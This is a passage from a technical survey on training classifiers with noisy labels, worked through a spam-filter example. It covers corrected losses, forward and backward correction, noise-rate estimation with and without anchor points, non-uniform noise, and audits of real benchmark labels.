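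### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues also give a repair that works for any bounded loss and any hypothesis class. It replaces the loss ℓ with a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the possible recorded labels equals the loss on the true label. If t is the score that the classifier gives a message, the corrected loss must satisfy

(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃(t, +) + ρ₊ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, +)

ρ₋ℓ̃(t, +) + (1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, −).

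The first line covers messages that are truly spam and the second covers legitimate ones. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(t, −) − ρ₋ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Any classifier's expected corrected loss on noisy labels then equals its expected original loss on clean labels. For the 0-1 loss and the example's rates, the corrected values are:

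| Recorded label | Filter flags the message | Filter passes the message |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Not spam | 1.2 | −0.2 |

If a filter correctly flags a spam message, the corrected loss is −0.8 with probability 0.6 and 1.2 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. Over the whole population, the average corrected loss is 0.15 for A and 0.225 for B. Reweighting recovers the right order, and the corrected loss recovers the clean risks as well.

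The price is a higher variance. The 0-1 loss takes only the values 0 and 1, while the corrected loss ranges from −0.8 to 1.8. For filter A, the variance per message rises from 0.13 with clean labels to 0.79 with noisy ones, so measuring its clean risk to the same precision takes about six times as many messages. The bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove contains a similar factor. One of its terms measures how easily the hypothesis class can fit random labels, and the correction multiplies this term by up to

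(1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

which is 2.6 in the example and 10 when both rates are 0.45.

The correction can also make training harder, since subtracting one convex loss from another may give a non-convex function. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss stays convex if the original is convex and curves equally for both labels at every score. The squared and logistic losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not.

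They compared the corrected logistic loss with a weighted support vector machine on six small benchmark datasets. With class error rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected loss was more accurate on four datasets and the weighted machine on two. The corrected loss scored 84 per cent against the weighted machine's 57 on one heart disease dataset, but 80 against 92 on a thyroid disease dataset. Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. For example, on the breast cancer data in this comparison, the corrected loss reached 70.1 per cent, about the same as always predicting the larger class, which contains 186 of the 263 patients (70.7 per cent).

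### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the two equations become one for each true class, and the correction uses the whole transition matrix T, which has a row for each true class. The corrected losses are the inverse of T times the vector of losses that a prediction would incur under each possible label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls this backward correction. For two classes it reduces to the formula above, and the four numbers in the last table are the entries of the inverse matrix.

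Those entries can be large and of opposite signs. For the first section's asymmetric three-folder matrix with no zero entries, they range from −1.57 to 2.71. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* notes that such coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes a network harder to train.

The alternative, forward correction, keeps the same loss but changes the predictions. The network estimates the probability of each true class, the training program multiplies these estimates by T to get probabilities for the recorded labels, and the loss compares these with the labels actually recorded. For the ambiguous message in the report's first section, the asymmetric matrix turns true probabilities of 0.40 for spam, 0.38 for promotion and 0.22 for the third class into 0.342, 0.354 and 0.304. Ordinary training would push the network towards the second set, which puts promotion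 ahead of spam. With forward correction, the network fits the recorded labels best when it outputs the first set, so spam stays ahead.

Forward correction needs no inverse during training and produces no negative losses, and it often did better than backward correction in the experiments in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Both methods usually came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of training on clean labels, in settings where noise could reduce the accuracy of ordinary training by 40 per cent or more. Backward correction has the stronger theoretical guarantee because it restores the clean risk of every model, while forward correction is guaranteed to find the minimiser of the clean risk only if the network can represent the true probabilities.

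A large network can also memorise wrong labels, whichever correction it is trained with. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) points out that wrong labels set a minimum for the noisy risk. A training loss below that minimum is a sign of memorisation, so the paper proposes imposing a lower bound on the loss during training.

### Measures that need no noise rates

All these repairs use the noise rates. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, avoid using these rates by judging a filter on its balanced error. This is the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, regardless of how common spam is.

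Let α be the share of messages recorded as spam that are really legitimate, and β the share recorded as legitimate that are really spam. In the example α is 1/7 and β is 4/13. Among messages recorded as spam, the filter passes a share (1 − α)m + α(1 − a). Among those recorded as legitimate, it flags a share (1 − β)a + β(1 − m). The average of the two is

noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β) × clean balanced error + (α + β)/2.

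This is a straight line with a positive slope whenever α + β is below one, and it has the same form for every filter. The noisy balanced error is therefore 0.308 for A and 0.349 for B, which ranks them correctly. We can compute these figures without knowing α, β or the noise rates.

The same line, with the same slope and constant, applies to AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With noisy labels, each comparison pairs a message recorded as spam with one recorded as legitimate. If both labels are right, the noisy comparison gives the same result as the clean one. If both are wrong, it gives the opposite result. If only one is wrong, the two messages belong to the same class, so each is equally likely to score higher. In the example, a scoring rule with a clean AUC of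 0.90 has a noisy AUC of 0.72, and one with a clean AUC of 0.80 has a noisy AUC of 0.66.

Balanced error ranks A and B correctly because half of the mail is spam, so it equals clean risk. If only a tenth were spam, A would be wrong on 19 per cent of messages and B on 8.5 per cent, but balanced error would still favour A. It would then be the wrong measure for a designer who cares about the total number of errors, even though label noise does not change how it ranks classifiers. Menon and colleagues show that, among all weighted sums of the two error rates, only balanced error and its multiples keep a straight-line relationship between their clean and noisy values under every combination of noise rates and class sizes.

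The guarantee also covers only counts of errors, not the surrogate losses that most programs minimise in training. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that a surrogate version of balanced error or AUC gains an extra term under noise. The term is constant if the loss is symmetric; otherwise it varies between classifiers and can move the minimiser. Menon and colleagues suggest estimating p̃(x) with a flexible model and flagging messages whose p̃(x) exceeds the share of all messages recorded as spam. In the example that share is 35 per cent, the same threshold that the noise rates gave earlier.

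They tested this on Spambase, a public collection of emails, by mislabelling 20 per cent of the positive class and 40 per cent of the negative class in 100 random trials. Average balanced error rose from 6.9 to 10.5 per cent. The method's target is correct at any noise level, but noise makes p̃ harder to estimate from a finite sample.

### Reading the rates from noisy labels

When one class is larger, it is hard to minimise clean risk without knowing the noise rates, and sometimes nobody can estimate them by inspecting examples and counting the wrong labels. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Physicists can collect almost pure gamma rays to train it, but the fission sources that produce neutrons also emit gamma rays, so about half of the "neutron" examples may be something else.

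The equation for p̃ gives a way to estimate the rates. If some messages are certain to be legitimate and others certain to be spam, then p̃ has a minimum of ρ₋ and a maximum of 1 − ρ₊. Menon and colleagues therefore train a model to estimate p̃ and calculate both rates from the range of its estimates. In the example, the estimates would run from 0.1 to 0.6, which gives the correct rates, ρ₋ = 0.1 and ρ₊ = 0.4.

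An anchor point is an input whose true class is certain or nearly certain. At an anchor point for spam, the probabilities of the recorded labels are the spam row of the transition matrix, so one anchor point per class gives the whole matrix. The usual procedure is to train a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, take the input to which the network assigns the highest probability of that label as the anchor point. *Dual T* (2020) described finding anchor points with a guarantee as an unsolved problem for more than two classes.

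This procedure depends on the model's most extreme outputs, which are often its least reliable. Menon and colleagues recommend replacing the minimum and maximum with the 1st and 99th percentiles, computed on data the model did not train on. They also warn against simple models. A linear logistic regression can give probabilities close to 0 and 1 for extreme inputs however noisy the labels are, and a designer who trusted that range would conclude there was no noise.

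### Why the rates may not be identifiable

If no anchor points exist, even unlimited noisy data may not determine the error rates. For example, a designer who knows p̃ exactly and sees that it ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 can't tell from the data which of the three explanations in the table is right, because all three produce identical data.

| ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Range of p | Correct threshold on p̃ | True spam probability when p̃ = 0.4 |
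|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A message with p̃ = 0.4 is probably spam under the first explanation and probably legitimate under the other two. The designer needs outside knowledge to choose between them. Assuming that anchor points exist for both classes leaves only the first row, where p reaches both 0 and 1.

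Blanchard and colleagues give a slightly weaker condition under which the noisy data determine the error rates, provided α + β is below one. The two classes must be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture that contains some portion of the other. Spam would fail this test if, say, a tenth of it were statistically indistinguishable from a random sample of legitimate mail. Menon and colleagues show that the condition amounts to p(x) coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, even if it never reaches them.

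Whether two classes are mutually irreducible can depend on details that are easy to overlook, such as their spreads. Two bell curves with different means and equal spreads meet the condition, since far enough to either side one class vastly outnumbers the other. If one curve is wider, it dominates far enough out on both sides, and no input is certain to belong to the narrower class. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and means two units apart, up to 26 per cent of the wider class could be mistaken for a sample of the narrower one. An estimator that assumes irreducibility would treat that portion as mislabelled. With means six units apart, the figure is only 0.1 per cent, so the condition nearly holds when the classes are far apart.

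Assuming irreducibility means choosing the explanation with the most label noise that the data allow. Blanchard and colleagues defend this choice with a theorem about rules that recover clean classes from noisy ones. The theorem covers any rule that works for every pair of distinct distributions, treats the two classes alike and has an output that changes continuously with the noise. If the rule accepts a pair of classes as clean, it must also recover that pair after slight contamination. Any rule that meets these conditions returns the irreducible solution. The theorem makes irreducibility the natural default for someone who knows nothing else about the classes, but the assumption can still be false for a particular dataset.

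According to *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), methods that rely on anchor points estimate the matrix badly when the data has none, and the resulting classifiers are worse. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) shows that consistent estimation is possible without them. This still requires another assumption, because the three explanations in the table fit the same data equally well.

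### What a wrong estimate costs

For two classes, the correct threshold on p̃ is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which depends only on the difference between the error rates. Menon and colleagues point out that a rough estimate of that difference may therefore be enough. In the example, estimates of 0.3 and 0 would give the right threshold even though both are wrong, whereas estimating 0.25 for each would get the average right but leave the threshold uncorrected at 0.5.

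An error in the estimated difference between the two error rates matters more when there is more noise. If the estimate is off by 0.1, the threshold on p̃ moves by 0.05, and the threshold on the true probability moves by 0.05/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), or 0.1 in the example. A larger error may not change the choice between A and B. The true difference is 0.3, and reweighting selects A as long as the estimate is above about 0.13.

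A missing anchor point causes only a small error if the best candidate almost certainly belongs to the class. If the message most likely to be spam has p(x) = 0.9, its p̃(x) is 0.55, and the designer will estimate ρ₊ as 0.45 instead of 0.4. The filter then flags messages whose true probability of being spam is above 0.45, which is close to the correct threshold of 0.5.

On Spambase, with rates of 0.2 and 0.4, Menon and colleagues reached an average error rate of 10.8 per cent with estimated rates and 10.3 per cent with the true ones. Training on clean labels gave 6.5 per cent, so most of the increase in error came from the noise and little from estimating the rates. With many classes, the estimates can matter far more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* reports a high-noise case where estimating the matrix removed most of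 the benefit of the correction. It attributes this to the combination of heavy noise and only 500 images per class.

Natarajan and colleagues describe their methods as fairly robust to misstated rates, but their test may be too easy. They started from equal true rates and changed both by the same amount, up to 0.4. If both changes go in the same direction, the difference between the rates stays at zero and the correct threshold does not move.

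They also suggest choosing the rates by cross-validation, keeping the values that give the best accuracy on held-out data. In their experiments the held-out labels were noisy too. When the true rates are unequal, accuracy on such labels favours B over A, so tuning this way can undo the repair. Balanced error on the held-out labels would be a safer criterion if the classes are of similar size.

### Estimates with guarantees

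*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) proves the first bounds on the error in estimating the transition matrix from a given sample size. Earlier theory showed only that some estimators recover the true matrix with unlimited data.

Its method replaces the single anchor point with a group of inputs. To estimate the spam row, it searches for a group that makes up at least a set share of all mail and in which as many messages as possible have a spam label. It then counts how often each label occurs among held-out messages in that group. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry in the row is within

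C(r + ε) + √(2 ln(c/δ)/n)

of the truth, where n is the number of held-out messages in the group and c the number of classes. The term r is the smallest share of non-spam that any group of the required size could contain, and ε measures how far the search falls short of the best group. For two classes, C is 2/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), or 4 in the example.

Suppose the search finds the best group, 1 per cent of it is not spam, and it contains 10,000 held-out messages. With δ = 0.05, the bound allows an error of 4 points from the impurity and 2.7 from sampling. The first figure is an overestimate, since an impurity of 1 per cent would bias the estimate by only half a point. A smaller group can be purer but leaves fewer messages to count, so the designer must balance the two terms. If there are no anchor points, r stays above zero however small the group is, and the bound gives the error that may remain.

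Estimating p̃ at a single point is much harder, especially when the inputs have many features. In unfavourable cases with ten features and a moderately smooth p̃, halving the error of the anchor-point method takes about 4,000 times as much data, while halving the sampling term in the new bound takes four times as much. In tests on images of handwritten digits and on a dataset of letters, the anchor-point method's error levelled off as the sample grew, while the new method's error kept falling in parallel with the error of a benchmark estimator given the true matrix as its starting point.

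The new method solves a separate search problem for each class, which is slow when there are many classes. It may work poorly for rare classes because they have few inputs from which to form a pure group. It also assumes that the noise is uniform.

A designer who can check some of the labels can avoid the identification problem. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* studies chest X-rays with a large set of automatically extracted labels and a small set that experts have checked. The checked images have both a true and a noisy label, so the method can estimate the noise rates from them directly, without anchor points. It then estimates p̃ from the large set and relabels only images whose p̃ is clearly above or below the shifted threshold, with a safety margin for errors in the estimated rates. It sends some of the remaining images to experts,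 or gives them provisional labels that it redraws during training.

For the spam filter, such an audit could be fairly small. Finding 400 spam messages would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 0.4 to within about five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

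## Non-uniform noise and the conditions under which the minimiser survives

Users of a spam filter probably label some kinds of message more carelessly than others. Few people mislabel a demand for their bank details, but many report a shop's newsletter that they once asked for, or leave an unwanted one unreported. This makes the noise non-uniform, and a filter's mistakes have little effect on its noisy risk where the labels are unreliable. A filter that makes most of its mistakes on such messages can therefore have a lower noisy risk than one that makes fewer mistakes overall. Some conditions on the noise and the hypothesis class rule this out.

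### Errors count for less where labels are noisy

Take two classes and separable data, and let ρ(x) be the probability that the recorded label at input x is wrong. If a classifier f is right at x, it disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ(x). If f is wrong, it disagrees with probability 1 − ρ(x). Each mistake therefore adds 1 − 2ρ(x) to the expected number of disagreements, and averaging over all inputs gives

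R̃(f) = E[ρ(x)] + E[(1 − 2ρ(x)) · 1{f is wrong at x}],

where the last factor is 1 if f is wrong and 0 if it is right. Manwani and Sastry derived this formula for the 0-1 loss, and Ghosh and colleagues extended it to every symmetric loss.

The first term is the same for all classifiers. The second is the clean risk with each error weighted by 1 − 2ρ(x). This weight is a special case of the "relative signal strength" used in a later section. If ρ(x) is constant, every error has the same weight, so classifiers rank in the same order under noisy and clean risk. In separable data each input has only one true class, so the formula also covers noise rates that depend on the class.

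Suppose that 60 per cent of all mail comes from shops (region A) and has a label error rate of 0.45, while the other 40 per cent (region B) has a label error rate of 0.05. Classifier f₁ is wrong on 20 per cent of all messages, all in region B, and classifier f₂ is wrong on 40 per cent, all in region A. The average label error rate is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29, and the weights are 0.1 in region A and 0.9 in region B.

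| Classifier | Clean risk | Noisy risk |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ (errors in region B) | 0.20 | 0.29 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.47 |
| f₂ (errors in region A) | 0.40 | 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.33 |

f₂ has the lower risk on the noisy labels, even though it makes twice as many mistakes on the clean ones. A larger sample would only make f₂ more certain to be chosen. Yet the noise is mild in that, at each input, both classes have the same label error rate, which is always below one half.

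### When the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier

If we add a perfect classifier to f₁ and f₂, its noisy risk is 0.29, which is lower than theirs. More generally, the classifier that minimises noisy risk also minimises clean risk if the noise is class-preserving and the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier.

As the first section showed, the Bayes classifier has the lowest noisy risk of all classifiers under class-preserving noise, so it also minimises noisy risk within the class. Any other classifier with the same noisy risk must also predict a most probable recorded label almost everywhere. That label is also a most probable true label, so the classifier has the same clean risk as the Bayes classifier.

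Both parts of the condition matter. The choice between f₁ and f₂ goes wrong, even though the noise is class-preserving, because neither is the Bayes classifier. It also goes wrong if the perfect classifier is added but the rate of label errors in region A rises to 0.55. A classifier's errors in that region then have a weight of −0.1, so they lower its noisy risk. The perfect classifier has a noisy risk of 0.35 and f₂ has one of 0.31, so minimising noisy risk selects f₂ again.

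With two classes, noise whose rate depends only on the input is class-preserving if the rate stays below one half. This follows from the identity in the first section. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, credit this result to a 2018 paper by Menon and colleagues.

Noise that depends on both the input and the class is harder to handle. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below one at every input, so recorded labels are informative at each input, not only on average. This does not make the noise class-preserving. Suppose ρ₊ and ρ₋ are 0.4 and 0.1 for messages from shops, and 0.1 and 0.4 for all other mail. A recorded spam probability of 0.5 then means a true probability of 0.8 for a shop's message and 0.2 for any other. The shifted threshold that corrects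 for uniform noise would have to be 0.35 for shops' messages and 0.65 for other mail, but a designer who knows only the average rates would use 0.5 for both.

### When some classifier makes no errors

Manwani and Sastry prove that if the hypothesis class contains a classifier with zero clean risk, and ρ(x) is below one half everywhere, that classifier also minimises the noisy risk. Applying this result doesn't require knowing how the noise varies. A classifier without errors has a noisy risk of E[ρ(x)]. Errors on clean labels add to this risk with weight 1 − 2ρ(x), which is always positive, so every classifier that errs on a positive share of inputs has a higher noisy risk.

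For the 0-1 loss, this is a special case of the Bayes classifier condition, because a perfect classifier is a Bayes classifier and, on separable data, any label error rate below one half is class-preserving. It is useful because it replaces a claim about probabilities at every input with two simpler claims, that the right rule is among the candidates and that no kind of message has mostly wrong labels.

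Manwani and Sastry also show how the guarantee fails when no allowed classifier is perfect. In their example, a curve separates 16 equally likely points in a plane into two classes, but the classifiers are straight lines. The best line misclassifies two points, for a clean risk of 12.5 per cent. Another line misclassifies four, including one of those two. The shared error cancels when the two lines are compared. Suppose the noise rate is 0.125 at the point that only the best line gets wrong, and 0.4 at each of the three that only the other line gets wrong. The best line's error then has weight 0.75, while the other line's three errors have a total weight of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The worse line therefore has the lower noisy risk, whatever the noise rates at the remaining points.

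A quadratic rule separates these points perfectly, so allowing quadratic boundaries would restore the guarantee, although a richer class needs more data. If the best candidate is only nearly perfect, the loss of accuracy is limited, and a later section gives the bounds.

### When the noise rate is uncorrelated with accuracy

Restricted classes often contain neither a perfect classifier nor the Bayes classifier. Their classifiers can still rank in the same order on noisy labels as on clean ones if the noise is symmetric at each input and each classifier's errors are no more common where the labels are noisy than elsewhere. Toner and Storkey express the second condition using the covariance between the noise rate and the classifier's error.

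Let g(x) be the probability that the prediction of f at x is correct, and let the noise at x be symmetric with rate ρ(x). With c classes, the prediction matches the recorded label with probability

(1 − ρ(x))g(x) + (ρ(x)/(c − 1))(1 − g(x)) = g(x) − (c/(c − 1))ρ(x)g(x) + ρ(x)/(c − 1).

The first term on the left covers correct predictions whose labels survive. The second covers wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. To average this over all inputs, write ρ for the mean noise rate. The mean of g(x) is the clean accuracy, 1 − R(f), and the mean of the product ρ(x)g(x) is ρ(1 − R(f)) + Cov(g(x), ρ(x)). Subtracting the average match from one gives

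R̃(f) = R(f)(1 − cρ/(c − 1)) + ρ + (c/(c − 1)) Cov(g(x), ρ(x)).

Without the last term, the noisy risk is linear in the clean risk, as it is for symmetric uniform noise. If the covariance is zero for every classifier in the class and the mean noise rate is below (c − 1)/c, the noisy risk ranks the classifiers in the same order as the clean risk, even if the data are not separable.

In the two-region example, f₁ is right on all of region A and half of region B. The mean of ρ(x)g(x) is therefore 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.28. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.232 gives a covariance of 0.048. It is positive because f₁ is more accurate where the labels are noisier, so more of its correct predictions count as errors. For f₂ the mean is 0.11 and the covariance is 0.11 − 0.6 × 0.29 = −0.064. The noisy risks are

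f₁: 0.20 × 0.42 + 0.29 + 2 × 0.048 = 0.47

f₂: 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.29 − 2 × 0.064 = 0.33,

which agrees with the earlier calculation.

If each classifier had spread its errors evenly over the two regions, both covariances would be zero, the noisy risks would be 0.374 and 0.458, and f₁ would rank first. The ranking also stays the same if all the candidates have the same covariance, or if the differences are small compared with the gaps in clean risk. Here f₁ would still rank first if the covariance of f₂ were up to 0.042 lower than that of f₁, but it is 0.112 lower.

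Symmetry at each input also matters. In the previous section's comparison of two filters, the noise did not vary with the input, but the worse filter still scored better on the noisy labels because the classes had different error rates.

Toner and Storkey doubt that trained classifiers meet the condition, because such classifiers learn from labels with the same noise. A simpler reason for doubt is that messages people find hard to label may well be hard for a classifier too, which would make the covariance negative for most candidates. This does little harm if it affects all candidates about equally.

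Their experiments in choosing network snapshots had mixed results under non-uniform noise. On MNIST, the snapshots chosen with noisy labels were on average within 0.2 percentage points of those chosen with clean labels. On EMNIST, a related dataset of handwritten characters, they were worse for all six training losses. The gap was 0.5 to 2.6 points for five losses and 21 points for the sixth, whose runs varied widely. The noise in both datasets was also asymmetric, so the covariance alone cannot explain the difference.

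### The same data with a different target

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the requirement of a perfect classifier can be met even when the classes overlap, because nobody observes the noise-free labels. We can therefore take the Bayes classifier's predictions as the true labels, as in the first section, and treat the overlap as non-uniform noise.

Let m(x) be the probability of the less common class at x, and let ordinary labelling errors occur there at a rate ρ(x) that is the same for both classes. The recorded label then differs from the new target with probability

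ρ′(x) = m(x)(1 − ρ(x)) + (1 − m(x))ρ(x).

For a message that is spam with probability 0.7 and has a labelling error rate of 0.2, the new noise rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. In general, 1 − 2ρ′(x) equals (1 − 2m(x))(1 − 2ρ(x)), so the new rate is below one half whenever m(x) and ρ(x) are both below one half. The theorem about perfect classifiers then applies if the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier. We already needed this condition in the overlapping case, so redescribing the problem adds no new guarantee for a restricted class.

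It does change which classifier counts as best. Suppose now that every recorded label in the two regions is correct and the classes overlap. In region A, messages with the same description belong to the more common class 55 per cent of the time, and in region B 95 per cent of the time. Let f₁ predict the less common class for half of region B, and f₂ for two thirds of region A. Their true error rates are 0.47 and 0.33, so f₂ is the better classifier, and choosing by the recorded labels correctly selects it.

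If the target is instead the more common class, the same labels have noise rates of 0.45 and 0.05. The clean risks are then 0.20 and 0.40, so f₁ is better. A designer who wants to predict what each message really is should choose f₂, and one who wants to match the Bayes classifier as often as possible should choose f₁. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show which target is right.

### Evidence from real labels

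Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested whether the noise in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes, is uniform. They trained a network on half the images and found that it disagreed with 16.05 per cent of the noisy labels in the other half. Under uniform noise, images of the same true class differ in their recorded labels only by chance, so the best a classifier can do is predict the most frequent recorded label for each true class. Using an estimated transition matrix, Chen and colleagues calculated that any classifier would disagree with at least 38.17 per cent of the labels if the noise were uniform.

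By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a gap this large under uniform noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This bound assumes that the estimated matrix and class sizes are exact, and near-duplicate images in the two halves could also have helped the network. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a 22-point gap. More likely, the network learned to predict many of the wrong labels from the images.

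Discarding mislabelled examples would not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect filter changes the distribution of inputs, because it removes a larger share of the examples where the noise is high. In the two-region example, region A would shrink from 60 to 46 per cent of the data. f₁ would have the lower risk on the filtered data, but its risk would be 0.27 instead of 0.20, and the other classifier's would be 0.31 instead of 0.40.

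Researchers can examine the noise more directly when they have both clean and noisy labels for the same images. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10, to create CIFAR-N. A single worker's label was wrong for about 18 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and a majority vote of three workers was wrong for 9 per cent. For CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image, 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

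They then divided each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images and counted the wrong labels in each. The pattern of mistakes varied far more between clusters of the same class than it did under artificial uniform noise with the same average transition matrix (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The test repeats the clustering on altered versions of the same images, so the repetitions are not independent and the p-value is probably too small. The differences between clusters are also visible in their charts.

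Some of this noise is not class-preserving. For the CIFAR-100 classes "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the most common label was a wrong one. If the correct label were the most probable for every streetcar image, it would also be the most probable over the whole class. Sampling error aside, some streetcar images must therefore be more likely to be given a particular wrong label than the right one.

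Human errors also reduced accuracy more than artificial ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual cross-entropy loss were 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate on clean test images when they learned from human labels than when they learned from uniform noise with the same matrix. Forward correction, which assumes a uniform matrix, showed a gap of 4 to 7 points. The gap was close to zero for some more elaborate methods, and small for most methods on CIFAR-100. Tests with artificial uniform noise can therefore overstate how well a method would work in practice. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* offers another test, which creates wrong labels by blurring or otherwise degrading the inputs, so researchers can often trace an error to its cause.

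A more recent audit found input-dependent errors in scanned documents. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels in the most widely used benchmark for document classification, whose pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, counting those of pages that fit no category or more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. Uniform asymmetric noise could produce those differences, but some errors are concentrated in particular kinds of page. Of 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", 375 are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test set.

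The best published model agrees with 98.8 per cent of the test labels. If about a tenth of the test labels are wrong, the model must reproduce most of the errors. It probably reproduces some of them by copying labels from the training set, which contains near-duplicates of 35 per cent of the test pages. Whatever the cause, a model that corrected the wrong labels would score lower on this benchmark than one that reproduced them.

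The audit's error rate also depends on which labels are treated as true. The original benchmark didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8 per cent of the "budget" pages and 3.8 per cent of the "invoice" pages in their first review. They assigned cheques to "budget", the more common label, which makes about 30 per cent of the cheques in these two categories mislabelled, compared with 70 per cent under the opposite rule. Treating the majority label as true also makes the noise on cheques class-preserving by definition, much as in the redescription by Ghosh and colleagues.

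Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, compared two definitions of the truth on the same annotations. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs of sentences, and later reviewed their own and each other's answers. When the consensus counted as the truth, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the others. That ratio is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous pairs. When each annotator's own later judgement counted as the truth, almost none of the variation in errors came from differences between the pairs, and most came from differences between the annotators. Annotators also rejected their own answers somewhat less often on the ambiguous pairs.

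## Which training losses survive label noise

Most of the guarantees so far concern the 0-1 loss, which changes only when a message crosses the filter's threshold. A small adjustment to the filter usually moves no message across, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. For this reason, and because of the computational hardness already described, few learning programs minimise the 0-1 loss, and they use a surrogate loss instead. Most of the usual surrogates lack the 0-1 loss's tolerance to label noise, even when the noise is symmetric and uniform.

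Manwani and Sastry compared training losses on the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements in which a straight boundary separates one species from two others. They flipped 30 per cent of the labels and measured how many true labels each method recovered. Minimising the 0-1 loss with a slow random search recovered 97.5 per cent when trained on clean labels and 97.1 per cent when trained on noisy ones. A support vector machine fell from 98.7 to 83.7 per cent, and logistic regression from 98.7 to 90.1. Each method was tested on the same flowers it was trained on, so these figures show resistance to wrong labels, not accuracy on new data.

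The usual surrogate losses are classification-calibrated, which means a low enough surrogate risk guarantees a low 0-1 risk. Ghosh and colleagues point out that calibration does not protect against label noise. Calibration relates two losses on the same labels, and noise changes the labels.

### A convex loss that fails on three messages

Manwani and Sastry give an example that can be worked by hand. In terms of the spam filter, suppose there are three equally common kinds of message, with 5, 10 and 11 suspicious words, and only the last kind is spam. The filter gives a message with x suspicious words the score t = x + b and flags it if t is positive, so its threshold is −b. Training minimises the exponential loss, which is e^(−t) for a message labelled spam and e^t for one labelled legitimate. AdaBoost, a popular method for combining weak rules, minimises the same loss.

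On clean labels the risk is

R(b) = (e^(5+b) + e^(10+b) + e^(−11−b)) / 3.

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = ½ ln(e^(−11) / (e^5 + e^10)) = −10.50. The threshold lies between 10 and 11 words, and the filter makes no errors.

Now flip every label with probability 0.3. The noisy risk is 0.7 times the clean risk plus 0.3 times the risk with all labels reversed. Collecting the terms in e^b and e^(−b) gives

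R̃(b) = (A e^b + B e^(−b)) / 3, where

A = 0.7(e^5 + e^10) + 0.3e^11 ≈ 33,485

B = 0.7e^(−11) + 0.3(e^(−5) + e^(−10)) ≈ 0.00205.

The minimum is at b = ½ ln(B/A) = −8.31. The filter now flags every ten-word message and misclassifies a third of the mail.

| Threshold | Clean exponential risk | Noisy exponential risk | Clean error rate | Noisy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.50 | 0.41 | 25.2 | 0% | 30% |
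| 8.31 | 1.85 | 5.5 | 33% | 43% |

Minimising the number of errors on the noisy labels would still give the right threshold. Minimising the exponential loss gives the wrong one because of the five-word messages, which are the easiest to classify. With the threshold at 10.50, their score is −5.5, so the loss is 0.004 for a correct label and 246 for a wrong one. These wrong labels account for 24.6 of the total noisy risk of 25.2. Lowering the threshold to 8.31 reduces the loss for each of them to 27, but misclassifies the ten-word messages.

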